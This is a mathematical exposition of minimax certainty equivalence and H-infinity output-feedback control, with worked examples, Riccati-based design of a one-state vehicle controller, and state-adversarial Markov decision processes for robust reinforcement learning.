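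If $c$ is below 1, an adversary that moves the state a distance $e$ from $m$ gains $(1-c)e^2$ against $u = m$. This gain has no upper limit, and no other control does better. The recipe still gives $m$ as the worst state, with value 0, so a designer who computed only $\hat x$ would not notice the problem. In H-infinity control, a low $c$ corresponds to demanding too small an attenuation level $\gamma$, and the linear theory turns the concavity requirement into a test on matrices.

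### Fear and expectation

In 1996, Bernhard aimed to put minimax control in exactly the same form as stochastic control. He replaced the expected value with the feared value and gave the other stochastic terms minimax counterparts, using an algebra in which maximisation replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication.

| Stochastic control | Minimax control |
|---|---|
| Probability density, with integral 1 | Penalty, with maximum 0 |
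| Integrate over outcomes | Maximise over outcomes |
| Multiply the densities of independent disturbances | Add their penalties |
| Divide by the probability of the reading | Subtract the penalty of the reading |
| Conditional density of the state | Normalised cost-to-come $Q_t$ |

James and colleagues derive this correspondence from a stochastic problem in which the noise has variance proportional to $\epsilon$ and the controller minimises the expectation of an exponential of the cost, which makes it averse to risk. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, sums turn into maxima, because $\epsilon \log(e^{a/\epsilon} + e^{b/\epsilon})$ approaches the larger of $a$ and $b$. For $a = 4$ and $b = 10$, this expression equals about 11.3 at $\epsilon = 5$ and about 10.002 at $\epsilon = 1$. In the same limit, a Gaussian density proportional to $e^{-w^2/2\epsilon}$ turns into the penalty $-w^2/2$, so the quadratic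 penalty on disturbances in H-infinity control comes from the Gaussian noise in the stochastic problem.

The parallel also explains the purpose of the constants $R_t$, which are all zero in the convex-concave case. Suppose the loss is the expected value of $(u-x)^2$. A controller that sees $x$ can reduce this loss to zero, while one that does not see $x$ incurs at least the variance of $x$. In the linear-Gaussian problem that variance does not depend on the readings, so the designer can compute the gap beforehand. Bernhard saw little hope of finding other cases in which the stochastic condition holds. The minimax condition is easier to meet, since any convex-concave problem satisfies it. For stochastic problems, Bozkurt and colleagues bound the performance loss from certainty equivalence rather than requiring it to be zero, and they allow any state estimate, not only the one with the smallest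 mean squared error.

Some control theorists doubted that the minimax principle separates estimation from control, because the worst state depends on the objective, whereas a Kalman filter depends only on the system and its noise. In the vehicle example, the worst state moved a metre towards the wall because the cost was higher near the wall. Bernhard replies that the weights in the minimax criterion correspond to the Gaussian law of the disturbances, on which the Kalman filter also depends. On this view, the whole function $Q_t$ is the counterpart of the filter. If the cost falls only on the final state, $Q_t$ contains only penalties, and the objective enters afterwards through $V_t$.

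I​n my reading of the mathematics the reply is weaker when costs accumulate along the way.

Past cost depends on which states the system passed through, so it differs between the candidates for the present state, and the cost-to-come has to include it. A designer who changes the running cost of a minimax controller therefore has to recompute the estimator. Under an expectation, past cost is a separate term that later decisions cannot change. Bernhard concedes something like this by calling it exceptional that the linear-Gaussian problem admits a running quadratic cost.

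### Where the principle fails

Let the true state be either $-1$ or $+1$, with no penalty on either, and let the cost again be $(u-x)^2$. A controller that sees the state achieves a cost of 0, while one that does not can guarantee at best a cost of 1, by playing $u = 0$. Both states tie for worst. A controller that picks $+1$ and acts on it plays $u = 1$, which gives a cost of 4 if the state is $-1$.

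The problem remains even without a tie. Suppose that the adversary pays a penalty $d$ if the state is $-1$. For any positive $d$, the worst state is $+1$ alone, but acting on it still exposes the controller to a net cost of $4 - d$ if the state is $-1$. The controller does better by making the net costs in the two states equal. Setting $(u-1)^2 = (u+1)^2 - d$ gives $u = d/4$, as long as $d$ is at most 4.

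| Penalty $d$ on state −1 | Net cost guaranteed by acting on +1 | Best control | Net cost it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The value when the state is observed is 0 in every row, so the last column is also the gap between the two orders. The gap changes with $d$, which depends on the readings, so no constant fixed in advance can account for it.

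Bernhard and Rapaport prove, in *Min-max certainty equivalence principle and differential games*, that in continuous time it is enough for the auxiliary problem, the search for the worst case, to have a unique solution. The optimal controller then follows from the full-information game. This differs from the table roughly because, during a very short interval, the controller can only slightly change how dangerous each state is, so a state that is strictly the worst remains so whatever the controller does. In a whole discrete step, moving $u$ from 0.25 to 1 is enough to make $-1$ the more dangerous state. *Sketch of a theory of nonlinear partial information Min-Max control*, which derives its condition from the cost-to-come, reports a matching difference between the two settings. Its condition is weaker than what direct methods had already given in continuous time, but stronger than what they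 had given in discrete time.

Bernhard and Rapaport also give an example of a pursuit game in which the principle yields the optimal control in one region, where the worst case is unique, but in another region the worst case is not unique and the optimal controller is not certainty-equivalent. *On the certainty equivalence principle and the optimal control* (James, 1994) gives further examples of both kinds. James and colleagues cite a counterexample from Bernhardsson's 1992 thesis and show that the value of the game with hidden states is at least $\max_x[V_t(x) + W_t(x)]$, and that the principle holds if the two are equal at every step and for every cost-to-come function.

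Several extensions of certainty equivalence keep some of its simplicity. Didinsky, Başar and Bernhard (1993), in *Structural properties of minimax policies for a class of differential games*, first extended it to problems where several disturbances are equally bad but all lead to the same worst state trajectory. For problems where the trajectories also differ, they defined a *generalised certainty equivalence*, which leads to controllers that keep the worst-case cost bounded. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, but a finite bound may be all an H-infinity designer needs.

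When exactly two states tie, one can use a function of pairs of states. In the example, if the state is known only to be $x_1$ or $x_2$, the controller should play the midpoint, for a loss of $(x_1 - x_2)^2/4$, which is 1 for the states $-1$ and $+1$. For differential games, a two-point version of Isaacs's equation extends this approach over time and gives necessary and sufficient conditions. With three or more tied states, the same approach would presumably need functions of three or more states.

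*Reduced Complexity Output Feedback Nonlinear H∞ Controllers and Relation to Certainty Equivalence* (Baras and Patel, 1995) proved that no other function of a single state can replace $V$ and restore optimality. If the value of the game with hidden states equals $\max_x[p(x) + Y(x)]$ for every cost-to-come $p$, then $Y$ must be the full-information value. This is because one possible $p$ describes a controller that is certain of its state, and for that controller the formula reduces to the full-information recursion.

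A more pessimistic function $Y$ can still give a valid guarantee. Baras and Patel require that the cost bound $\max_x[p(x) + Y(x)]$ always be at least as large as its worst-case value after the next step, under the best available control. The controller then achieves the chosen attenuation level, though perhaps not the lowest possible cost. If the system also meets a detectability condition, it settles to rest when disturbances stop. Their theorem concerns an infinite horizon, but the one-step example illustrates the idea. Setting $Y = 1$ at both states instead of $V = 0$ gives a cost bound of 1 for every $d$. The controller can always meet this bound, though it is higher than necessary when $d$ is 3.

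### Acting on the whole cost-to-come

The exact remedy is to stop choosing a single state. The idea has a long history: *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (2023) traces minimax control to Witsenhausen's 1966 thesis, and information states for it to Bertsekas and Rhodes in 1973. James and Baras applied it to nonlinear H-infinity control by treating the function $W_t$ as the state of a new game. The controller can compute $W_t$ from its own readings and controls, so it sees the state of this new game perfectly. The adversary's move is the next reading. Writing $G_t(W,u,y)$ for the update of the cost-to-come and, from here on, $U_t(W)$ for the guaranteed cost as a function of the unnormalised $W$, dynamic programming gives

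$$U_T(W) = \max_x\,[M(x) + W(x)], \qquad U_t(W) = \min_u \max_y\, U_{t+1}(G_t(W,u,y)).$$

This is the finite-horizon recursion in Bernhard's notation. James and Baras allow running costs and also treat the infinite horizon, which requires extra assumptions about stability. They showed that if any output-feedback controller solves the H-infinity problem, then one based on the cost-to-come does too. Designs that assume a particular filter from the start lack this guarantee and may fail on solvable problems.

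The recursion also accounts for how actions affect what the controller learns, which certainty equivalence leaves out. $V_{t+1}$ is the future cost of a controller that will see the state from the next step onward, so a controller that plans with it has no reason to choose an action for the sake of learning. Because $U_{t+1}$ depends on what the controller will know, the minimising control may accept slightly worse performance now to increase the adversary's penalty for later false observations.

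The drawback is the amount of computation required. James and Baras call their solution "doubly infinite dimensional" because $W_t$ is a function of the state and $U_t$ is a function of $W_t$. For a system with four state variables and 100 grid points for each, storing $W_t$ takes 100 million numbers. $U_t$ then has 100 million arguments, which makes it impossible to tabulate. James and colleagues already suggested looking for near-optimal finite-dimensional approximations.

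#### Finitely many states

Baras and James (1994), in *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines*, worked out the case of a machine with $n$ states. They give the adversary two separate disturbances, one that can change the next state and one that can change the reading. The information state is now a list of $n$ numbers, which the controller updates by

$$p_{t+1}(x') = \max_x\,[\,p_t(x) + \ell(x,u) - a(x,x',u) - b(x,y)\,].$$

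Here $\ell$ is the running cost, $a$ is the smallest penalty the adversary can incur for forcing a move from $x$ to $x'$, and $b$ is the smallest penalty for showing the reading $y$ when the state is $x$. If every move other than the ordinary one has an infinite penalty, the adversary can corrupt only the observations.

The earlier example fits this scheme. Suppose the state is fixed at $-1$ or $+1$, each false reading adds a penalty of 1 for the adversary, and the controller takes several readings before it acts once. After three readings of $+1$ and one of $-1$, the state $+1$ requires one false reading and the state $-1$ requires three. The difference is $d = 2$, and the table above gives $u = 0.5$. The controller should act fully on $+1$ only once the difference reaches 4, as it does after five readings of $+1$ and one of $-1$.

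With two states, the designer has to track only one number, because only the difference matters. With ten states there are nine numbers, and a grid with 100 points for each has $10^{18}$ points in total. The finite version is exact and easy to write down, but without further structure the designer can solve it only for small machines.

#### Hard limits on the error

If the adversary's errors are bounded rather than penalised, and the cost depends only on the final state, the cost-to-come is 0 for states that fit the data and $-\infty$ for all others. The information state is then the set of states that fit the data, which *Approximate Information States for Worst-case Control of Uncertain Systems* (2022) calls the conditional range. For the vehicle whose readings were off by at most one metre, this set was the interval from 7.5 to 8 metres, which takes two numbers to store. With running costs,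 the set is no longer sufficient, because the controller also has to know how much cost may have built up on the way to each state. The same paper handles this by including the accumulated cost in the state.

Baras and Patel (1998), in *Robust Control of Set-Valued Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems*, use the same link between feasible states and a finite cost-to-come for systems with bounded disturbances, and also recover certainty equivalence under suitable conditions. When the set of feasible states is too complicated to store, a coarser summary may be enough. *On Robust Control of Partially Observed Uncertain Systems with Additive Costs* (2022) defines approximate information states with a bounded loss in worst-case performance.

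#### Unknown linear systems

For a known linear system with quadratic costs, the cost-to-come is quadratic, and if its curvature is fixed, an estimate and one number are enough to describe it. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (Kjellqvist and Rantzer, 2024) extends this to the case where any of several linear models could be correct, and the adversary picks the model as well as the disturbances. The controller runs one estimator per model and records the largest net payoff the adversary could have collected if that model is true. With three models of two state variables each, nine numbers replace the infinite-dimensional cost-to-come function without approximation.

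Finding the best control as a function of those nine numbers is still hard, so Kjellqvist and Rantzer instead compute an upper bound on the cost by solving matrix inequalities. Their controller is certainty-equivalent with respect to the model. Every few steps it selects the model with the largest number and uses that model's feedback law until the next selection.

The waiting period mattered in one example, where the controller saw the state but did not know the sign of one of the system's gains. When an input's effect revealed the sign after one step, a selection at every step guaranteed $\gamma = 6$. When it took two steps, the software found no solution until the waiting period was also two steps, and the guaranteed $\gamma$ rose to 11.2. Kjellqvist and Rantzer attribute this to their upper bound, which does not capture the value of probing the system, so the longer period has to make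 up for it.

Kjellqvist and Rantzer then tried two unstable models that respond almost identically at first and differ only later. With a period of four steps, the method guaranteed $\gamma = 20$. In a simulation of 2,000 steps, the measured gain stayed below 0.9, while the output under a conventional self-tuning controller spiked at step 355. But the simulated disturbances were random, so the low gain is weak evidence of how close a real adversary could come to 20. They think the nearly indistinguishable model inflates the guarantee even when the actual system is benign. Their method also needs a finite list of models, and they do not yet have a rule for choosing a list that represents a continuous range.

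## Designing the linear controller

For a known linear plant with quadratic costs, the cost-to-come and the full-information value are both quadratic functions of the state. Two matrices determine their shapes, and the designer can compute both from the 1989 formulas of Doyle and colleagues before the controller takes its first reading. The resulting controller has only as many state variables as the plant. Earlier methods had solved the problem in principle, but they needed several equations of growing size and tended to produce controllers with many state variables.

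### Two Riccati equations and a coupling condition

Separate the pushes $w$ from the false readings $v$ and write the plant as

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu + Dw, \qquad y = Cx + v, \qquad \lVert z\rVert^2 = x^\top Q x + u^\top u.$$

The adversary's payoff is reduced by $\gamma^2$ times the combined energy of $w$ and $v$. Megretski's MIT lecture notes, *Algorithms for H-Infinity Optimization* (2004), derive the result for this simplified form. The general formulas have more terms but the same structure.

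Suppose first that the controller sees $x$. Its worst-case future cost is $x^\top X x$, where $X$ solves the control Riccati equation (a Riccati equation is quadratic in an unknown matrix):

$$A^\top X + XA + Q - X(BB^\top - \gamma^{-2}DD^\top)X = 0.$$

The best control is $u = -B^\top X x$ and the most harmful disturbance is $w = \gamma^{-2}D^\top X x$. Without the $DD^\top$ term, the Riccati equation for $X$ would be the one from ordinary linear-quadratic control, which has no adversary.

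The cost-to-come is a constant minus $\gamma^2 (x-\check x)^\top Y^{-1}(x-\check x)$, if $Y$ is invertible. Here $\check x$ is a running estimate, and $Y$ solves the estimation Riccati equation:

$$AY + YA^\top + DD^\top - Y(C^\top C - \gamma^{-2}Q)Y = 0.$$

Minimax certainty equivalence acts on the state that maximises the sum of the two functions,

$$x^\top X x - \gamma^2 (x-\check x)^\top Y^{-1}(x-\check x).$$

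This sum has a maximum only if the second term outweighs the first in every direction, which is equivalent to $\rho(XY) < \gamma^2$. The spectral radius $\rho$ of a matrix is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Setting the derivative to zero gives the worst-case state, $\hat x = (I - \gamma^{-2}YX)^{-1}\check x$.

The whole design goes as follows:

1. Choose $\gamma$.
2. Solve the control equation for its stabilising solution, the one under which the plant settles when both players use their best laws. Reject $\gamma$ if there is none, or if $X$ has a negative eigenvalue.
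3. Do the same for $Y$.
4. Check that $\rho(XY) < \gamma^2$.
5. Run the estimator $\dot{\check x} = A\check x + Bu + YC^\top(y - C\check x) + \gamma^{-2}YQ\check x$.
6. Compute $\hat x$ and apply $u = -B^\top X\hat x$.
7. Lower $\gamma$ if it passed steps 2 to 4, raise it if it did not, and repeat.

Software runs the tests first and builds the controller only at the end. The MATLAB routine that Megretski describes keeps one level known to work and one known to fail, and each test of the midpoint halves the interval between them. Ten tests shrink an interval of length 2 to about 0.002.

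No linear controller can achieve a level that fails the test. Megretski adds that nonlinear controllers cannot achieve a lower worst-case gain either, so the same limit applies to a neural network that controls the same plant.

### How each condition fails

Under the condition on $X$, a controller that sees the state can keep the adversary's future payoff finite. Numerical routines find $X$ from the eigenvectors of a larger matrix, the Hamiltonian. The condition can fail in two ways. The Hamiltonian's eigenvalues may reach the imaginary axis, in which case no stabilising solution exists, or $X$ may grow without limit as $\gamma$ falls and reappear at lower levels with a negative eigenvalue. Doyle and colleagues point out that in the second case the formula still yields a control law that meets the bound from rest, but the law leaves the plant unstable. A designer who checked only the input-output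 gain would miss the instability.

The condition on $Y$ concerns an adversary that hides its effect on the plant from the controller. Suppose it disturbs the plant and chooses $v = -Cx$, so that the sensor always reads zero. If the damage exceeds the adversary's penalty for doing this, it can increase its payoff without limit while the controller receives nothing it can react to. The numerical signs of failure are the same as for $X$.

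When only the coupling condition fails, a controller that saw the state would be safe, and the adversary could not gain by hiding the state alone. But the adversary can gain by doing both, driving the system to a state whose future damage outweighs the penalty for the false readings needed to conceal it. As $\gamma$ falls toward the value where the condition fails, the correction $(I - \gamma^{-2}YX)^{-1}$ grows without limit. Below that value, the computer may still return a finite matrix, so step 4 has to test the condition explicitly.

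As $\gamma$ falls, the coupling condition is usually the first to fail. Both $X$ and $Y$ grow, so the product $XY$ normally exceeds $\gamma^2$ before $X$ becomes infinite.

### A plant with one state

Let $x$ be a vehicle's distance from its proper line, and let the controller set its speed:

$$\dot x = u + w, \qquad y = x + v, \qquad z = (x, u).$$

Here $A = 0$ and all the other matrices are 1. Both Riccati equations reduce to $1 = X^2(1 - 1/\gamma^2)$, so

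$$X = Y = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - 1/\gamma^2}}.$$

A controller that measures the state can achieve any $\gamma$ above 1 but none below 1, because holding the vehicle still against a steady push takes a control as large as the push. If the state is hidden, $XY = \gamma^2/(\gamma^2 - 1)$ must be below $\gamma^2$, which requires $\gamma > \sqrt 2$. At $\gamma = 1.3$, for example, both Riccati equations have the positive solution 1.565, but the correction factor is $-2.2$, so the controller would steer as if the vehicle were on the other side of the line.

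At $\gamma = 2$, $X = Y = 1.155$ and the correction factor is $1/(1 - \tfrac{1}{3}) = 1.5$. The estimator and the correction combine into

$$\dot{\hat x} = -2.598\,\hat x + 1.732\,y, \qquad u = -1.155\,\hat x,$$

where $\hat x$ is already the worst-case state. This controller's actual worst-case gain is 1.84, since passing the test at 2 only guarantees a gain below 2.

The usual alternative is the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller, which is designed for Gaussian noise and acts on a Kalman filter's estimate. For equal noise in the dynamics and the sensor, it is $\dot{\hat x} = -2\hat x + y$, $u = -\hat x$. Its worst-case gain is $1 + \sqrt 2 \approx 2.41$. The adversary approaches this gain with a steady push of 1 and a steady sensor error of $-0.41$. The vehicle settles 2.41 from its line, but the sensor error hides part of this displacement. The sensor therefore reads 2, and the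 resulting control of $-1$ balances the push.

The last column of the table gives the long-run mean of $x^2 + u^2$ when $w$ and $v$ are independent white noise of unit intensity.

| Design | Correction factor | Controller | Worst-case gain | Average cost under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQG | 1 | $\dot{\hat x} = -2\hat x + y$, $u = -\hat x$ | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| $\gamma = 3$ | 1.14 | $\dot{\hat x} = -2.155\hat x + 1.212y$, $u = -1.061\hat x$ | 2.14 | 2.05 |
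| $\gamma = 2$ | 1.5 | $\dot{\hat x} = -2.598\hat x + 1.732y$, $u = -1.155\hat x$ | 1.84 | 2.38 |
| $\gamma = 1.5$ | 5 | $\dot{\hat x} = -7.454\hat x + 6.708y$, $u = -1.342\hat x$ | 1.50 | 7.12 |
| Limit $\gamma \to \sqrt 2$ | unbounded | $u = -\sqrt 2\,y$ | 1.41 | unbounded |

Lowering the worst-case gain raises the average cost modestly at first, then steeply. Moving from LQG to $\gamma = 2$ lowers the gain by 24 percent and raises the average cost by 19 percent. Moving from there to $\gamma = 1.5$ lowers the gain by another 19 percent but triples the average cost.

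In the limit the controller has no memory and multiplies the reading by $-\sqrt 2$. Trying the law $u = -gy$ for different $g$ shows where this number comes from. If the false reading alternates very quickly, the vehicle hardly moves and the output is just the control effort, $g$ times the false reading, so the gain is $g$. Against steady disturbances, the worst gain $\lambda$ is the positive solution of $\lambda^2 - \lambda/g - 1 = 0$, which falls as $g$ rises. The larger of the two gains is therefore smallest where they are equal, at $g = \sqrt 2$, and both are then $\sqrt 2$. The Riccati test shows that a controller with memory cannot achieve a smaller worst-case gain.

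With this law, the adversary can achieve the same gain of $\sqrt 2$ at every frequency. Megretski describes this as a general property of optimal H-infinity designs and a reason to avoid them, because the controller keeps reacting to arbitrarily fast sensor noise. With several sensors or controls, there may also be many optimal controllers, some much more complicated than necessary. Designers therefore usually stop somewhat above the lowest possible $\gamma$.

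The example also shows how much of the difficulty comes from the sensor. If pushes enter with a coefficient $b$, so that $\dot x = u + bw$, the lowest level becomes $\sqrt{1 + b^2}$, compared with $b$ under perfect measurements. As $b$ goes to zero, leaving an adversary that corrupts only the observations, the level falls only to 1, because a constant sensor error makes any stabilising controller hold the vehicle off its line by the same amount.

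### How the estimator differs from a Kalman filter

Unlike a Kalman filter, the H-infinity estimator depends on the running cost. The cost matrix $Q$ appears in it twice, in the equation for $Y$ and in the extra term $\gamma^{-2}YQ\check x$. In the example with $\gamma = 2$, doubling the weight on $x^2$ raises the estimator's gain on the reading from 1.155 to 1.414, while the Kalman gain stays at 1. The extra term pushes the estimate away from zero, towards states with a higher running cost.

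Doyle and colleagues explain the difference with an identity that follows from the control Riccati equation:

$$\lVert z\rVert^2 - \gamma^2\lVert w\rVert^2 + \frac{d}{dt}\big(x^\top Xx\big) = \lVert u + B^\top Xx\rVert^2 - \gamma^2\lVert w - \gamma^{-2}D^\top Xx\rVert^2.$$

The derivative integrates to zero over a run that starts and ends at rest, so the right-hand side is the adversary's net payoff, excluding the penalty for false readings. Its first term is the squared error in reproducing the ideal control $-B^\top Xx$, so the controller needs a good estimate of that quantity rather than of the state. The second term is zero when the adversary uses its worst push, so the estimator must assume that push instead of none. Neither point matters for a Kalman filter, because the best estimate of any linear function of the state is that function of the best state estimate, and the expected push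 is zero.

In this example, the controller designed for false readings responds more strongly to its sensor than the LQG controller does. For a sustained reading of 1, the LQG controller applies a control of $-0.5$, and the controller for $\gamma = 2$ applies $-0.77$. This happens because the game penalizes the adversary equally for pushes and false readings, and a concealed push has more effect when the controller responds weakly. A designer who thinks false readings are the likelier threat has to lower the penalty on them.

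As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, all the formulas reduce to those of LQG. John Doyle showed in 1978 that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margin against model errors. This is still a problem in practice. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) computed LQG controllers for the alignment system of the LIGO detectors. Every one that beat the existing hand-tuned controller on both performance measures had a poor phase margin, so a small extra delay in the loop could make it unstable. To fix this, the paper added an H-infinity bound to the LQG design.

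### Adversarial noise and hidden bias

A milder adversary chooses the probability distribution of the noise instead of the noise itself. Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, let it pick any distributions for the pushes and sensor errors within a given distance of a Gaussian model. They prove that the best controller is still linear in the readings, and that the adversary does best with Gaussian noise of zero mean and larger variance. In their numerical tests, the resulting controller greatly reduced the worst-case cost and lost almost no performance when the original model was right. Fochesato, Falconi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets*, also prove that a linear controller is optimal when the adversary faces a separate limit on the noise at each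 time step.

For these results, Taşkesen and colleagues require the noise terms to be uncorrelated, both across time and between the dynamics and the sensor, a restriction that H-infinity control does not impose. This rules out the worst attack on the LQG vehicle, which combined a steady push with a steady false reading. The resulting protection therefore differs from that of H-infinity control. For example, if the adversary inflates both noises by the same factor, the LQG controller for the vehicle does not change.

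In *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, Zhou and Hu (2026) study an attacker that biases the state and the sensor of a system whose LQG controller does not account for attacks. The attacker weighs the damage against the statistical evidence that the attack leaves in the sensor readings. Zhou and Hu derive the best attacks from Riccati equations, both for attackers that fix the bias in advance and for those that adapt it. In simulations, these attacks do better than simpler ones.

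By their equations, a constant bias in the vehicle's reading is hard to detect. If the attacker adds a bias $\tau$, the filter's estimate drifts towards the biased value, and the average gap between the reading and the filter's prediction shrinks as $\tau e^{-t}$. The expected log-likelihood ratio in favour of an attack therefore never exceeds $\tau^2/4$, however long the attack lasts. With $\tau = 1$ that is 0.25, far too little to rule out chance, while the average cost rises from 2 to 3 for as long as the bias continues. A lower $\gamma$ would not help, since the bias displaces the vehicle by the same amount under any stabilising controller.

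### Learning the controller by policy search

Solving the Riccati equations requires knowing $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. *Policy search*, the approach behind much of reinforcement learning, instead adjusts the controller's matrices step by step to lower the worst-case gain $J(K)$. This gain is not a convex function of these matrices, so a search might get stuck at a poor local minimum. It also has kinks, because it is a maximum over frequencies and a small change in the controller can shift the maximum from one frequency to another.

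Tang and Zheng (2023), in *On the Global Optimality of Direct Policy Search*, removed part of the first worry. They proved that a controller is globally optimal if it is stationary (roughly, no small change lowers the gain to first order) and also meets a non-degeneracy condition. But an algorithm normally stops near a stationary point and not exactly at one. Soleymani and Jaillet (2026), in *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, therefore bound the remaining loss:

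$$J(K) - J_{\text{best}} \le c\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the controller is from being stationary, $J_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest gain within a bounded region of suitably normalised controllers, and the constant $c$ depends on that region. A further continuity assumption also gives a rate of convergence. The paper leaves open whether practical algorithms stay among the controllers to which the bound applies, and it contains no experiments.

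It also describes a search over $\gamma$ that replaces the Riccati equations with convex feasibility tests. For the one-state vehicle, at most eleven tests, plus a final one to recover the controller, would bring the gain within 0.01 of $\sqrt 2$. The guarantee is complete, but the tests require the plant's matrices, just as the Riccati equations do. Soleymani and Jaillet leave learning from data to future work. A learner without a model may have to rely on measured costs alone, and *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* (2026) studies such methods for H-infinity control only when the controller observes the state.

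### Learning the controller from recorded data

Another approach computes a controller from one recording of the plant, without trial and error. *Dynamic Output-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Dissipativity and H2 Performance from Noisy Input-Output Data* (Kristović, Jokić and Lazar, 2026) considers every linear system that could have produced the recording, given a bound on the noise. It proves necessary and sufficient conditions for one controller, with one quadratic certificate of performance, to achieve a chosen $\gamma$ on all of these systems. Computing the controller requires solving a convex problem repeatedly while varying one number. A 2025 predecessor, *Dynamic Output-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Dissipativity and H2 Performance from Noisy Input-State Data*, required recordings of the full state.

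They tested the method on an unstable simulated system with 1,000 samples:

| Standard deviation of the noise in the data | Guaranteed $\gamma$ | Actual gain on the true system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.01 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| 0.05 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| 0.1 | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| 0.2 | 3.59 | 3.35 |

Without noise, designing from the data works as well as designing from the model. At the highest noise level, the guaranteed bound on the gain is only 7 percent above the actual gain. A second simulation, of a car's active suspension, repeated the design on 1,000 noisy recordings, and the actual gain never exceeded the bound.

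However, when recording the data, the designer must know the disturbance that the controller will later have to withstand, for instance by driving the car over a road of measured shape. The unknown noise also enters the equation that produces the next output and so influences later outputs, which means it is not a false reading of the kind an observation adversary produces. *Data-Driven Stabilization of Continuous-Time LTI Systems from Noisy Input-Output Data* (2025) allows for measurement noise in the recording, but its controller only stabilises the plant and does not guarantee an attenuation level.

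How much data a learner needs depends heavily on the plant. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the extra cost of a controller learned by any algorithm from a fixed set of recordings. The bound is high when small errors in some parts of the model greatly raise the cost and the data carry little information about those parts. Variants of Doyle's 1978 counterexample are among the hard cases. Feeding the learner a stack of recent observations, a common remedy in reinforcement learning, does not avoid the bound. The result concerns average cost under Gaussian noise, so it does not directly apply to $\gamma$, but it suggests choosing the recording experiment, and where possible the sensors, with the control task in mind.

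## Stating the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process

The linear designs assume that the plant's matrices are known, or at least that the plant is linear and can be learned from data. An agent that learns to play a video game from its screen cannot assume either, and the SA-MDP is meant for such agents.

Zhang and colleagues write it as a list $(S, A, B, R, p, \beta)$, an ordinary MDP plus the perturbation sets $B(s)$. One step runs as follows:

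1. The system is in the true state $s_t$.
2. The adversary picks an observation $\hat s_t = \nu(s_t)$ from $B(s_t)$.
3. The agent draws an action $a_t$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s_t)$.
4. The next state and the reward follow from $s_t$ and $a_t$.

Write $V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$ for the expected discounted reward from state $s$ when the agent uses $\pi$ and the adversary uses $\nu$. The worst-case value of a policy is

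$$\underline V_\pi(s) = \min_\nu V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s).$$

For a fixed policy, a Bellman equation determines this minimum, and a single adversary attains it from every state. Zhang and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher worst-case value from *any* state. Every ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic policy that is optimal in this sense, but an SA-MDP may have no optimal policy.

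### An example with three states

The example has three states, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, and two actions. Action 1 keeps the agent in its current state. Action 2 moves it from $S_1$ to $S_2$, from $S_2$ to $S_3$, and from $S_3$ back to $S_1$. The agent earns 1 for moving in $S_1$ and for staying in $S_2$ or $S_3$, and nothing otherwise. The adversary may show the agent any state in place of the true one. With a discount factor of $\beta = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100.

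(The transition list printed in the paper's appendix does not match its values. There, action 1 leads from $S_2$ to $S_3$ and back, so nobody could collect the rewards for staying, and the best return would be about 34. The rules above reproduce all the values in the paper.)

| Policy | From $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary optimum, worst attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
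| Flip a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |

The policy that is optimal without an adversary moves in $S_1$ and stays in the other two states. The adversary defeats it by showing $S_1$ as $S_2$, so that the agent stays when it should move, and showing the other two states as $S_1$, so that the agent moves when it should stay. The same attack works against six of the eight deterministic memoryless policies, namely those whose action depends on the observation. In each true state, the adversary shows an observation that triggers the wrong action, and the agent earns 0.

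That leaves always staying and always moving. Always staying earns 0 from $S_1$, and always moving earns about 33 from any state, so each does worse than the coin from at least one state. Deterministic policies can therefore be worse than stochastic ones in an SA-MDP. The coin helps because the agent behaves the same way whatever it sees, so the adversary gains nothing by changing its observations.

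No memoryless policy is best from every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from $S_2$ and $S_3$, because always staying does. It would therefore have to stay with certainty for every observation the adversary can show in those states, including $S_1$. But a policy that stays for every observation earns 0 from $S_1$, where the coin earns 50. Randomising doesn't remove this conflict, but it does allow better compromises than the coin. For example, an agent that stays with probability 0.9, whatever it sees, earns about 60.7 from $S_1$, 65.9 from $S_2$ and 63.4 from $S_3$.

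### Why fixed observation probabilities are not enough

A POMDP leaves out the adversary's ability to change its rule, as the same example shows. If the adversary that defeated the ordinary optimal policy never changes its rule, the observation probabilities are fixed and the agent faces a POMDP. This one is easy, because the agent only has to learn that "$S_2$" means $S_1$ and that "$S_1$" means one of the other two states. A policy that moves on seeing "$S_2$" and stays on seeing "$S_1$" earns 100 from every state.

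If the agent adopts that policy, however, the worst adversary changes. It now reports $S_1$ correctly and shows both $S_2$ and $S_3$ as $S_2$, which brings the agent's value back to 0. The worst adversary's observation probabilities depend on the policy, so no single POMDP describes the problem.

### Memory helps, but not from every state at once

In this example, an agent with memory can follow plans that no memoryless agent can. The adversary may show $S_1$ at every step whatever the true state, which makes the observations uninformative, but the agent can still count its own steps. If it knows that it starts in $S_1$, it can move once and then stay forever, which earns 100. The same plan earns 99 from $S_2$ but 0 from $S_3$, where the first move takes the agent to $S_1$ and it stays there.

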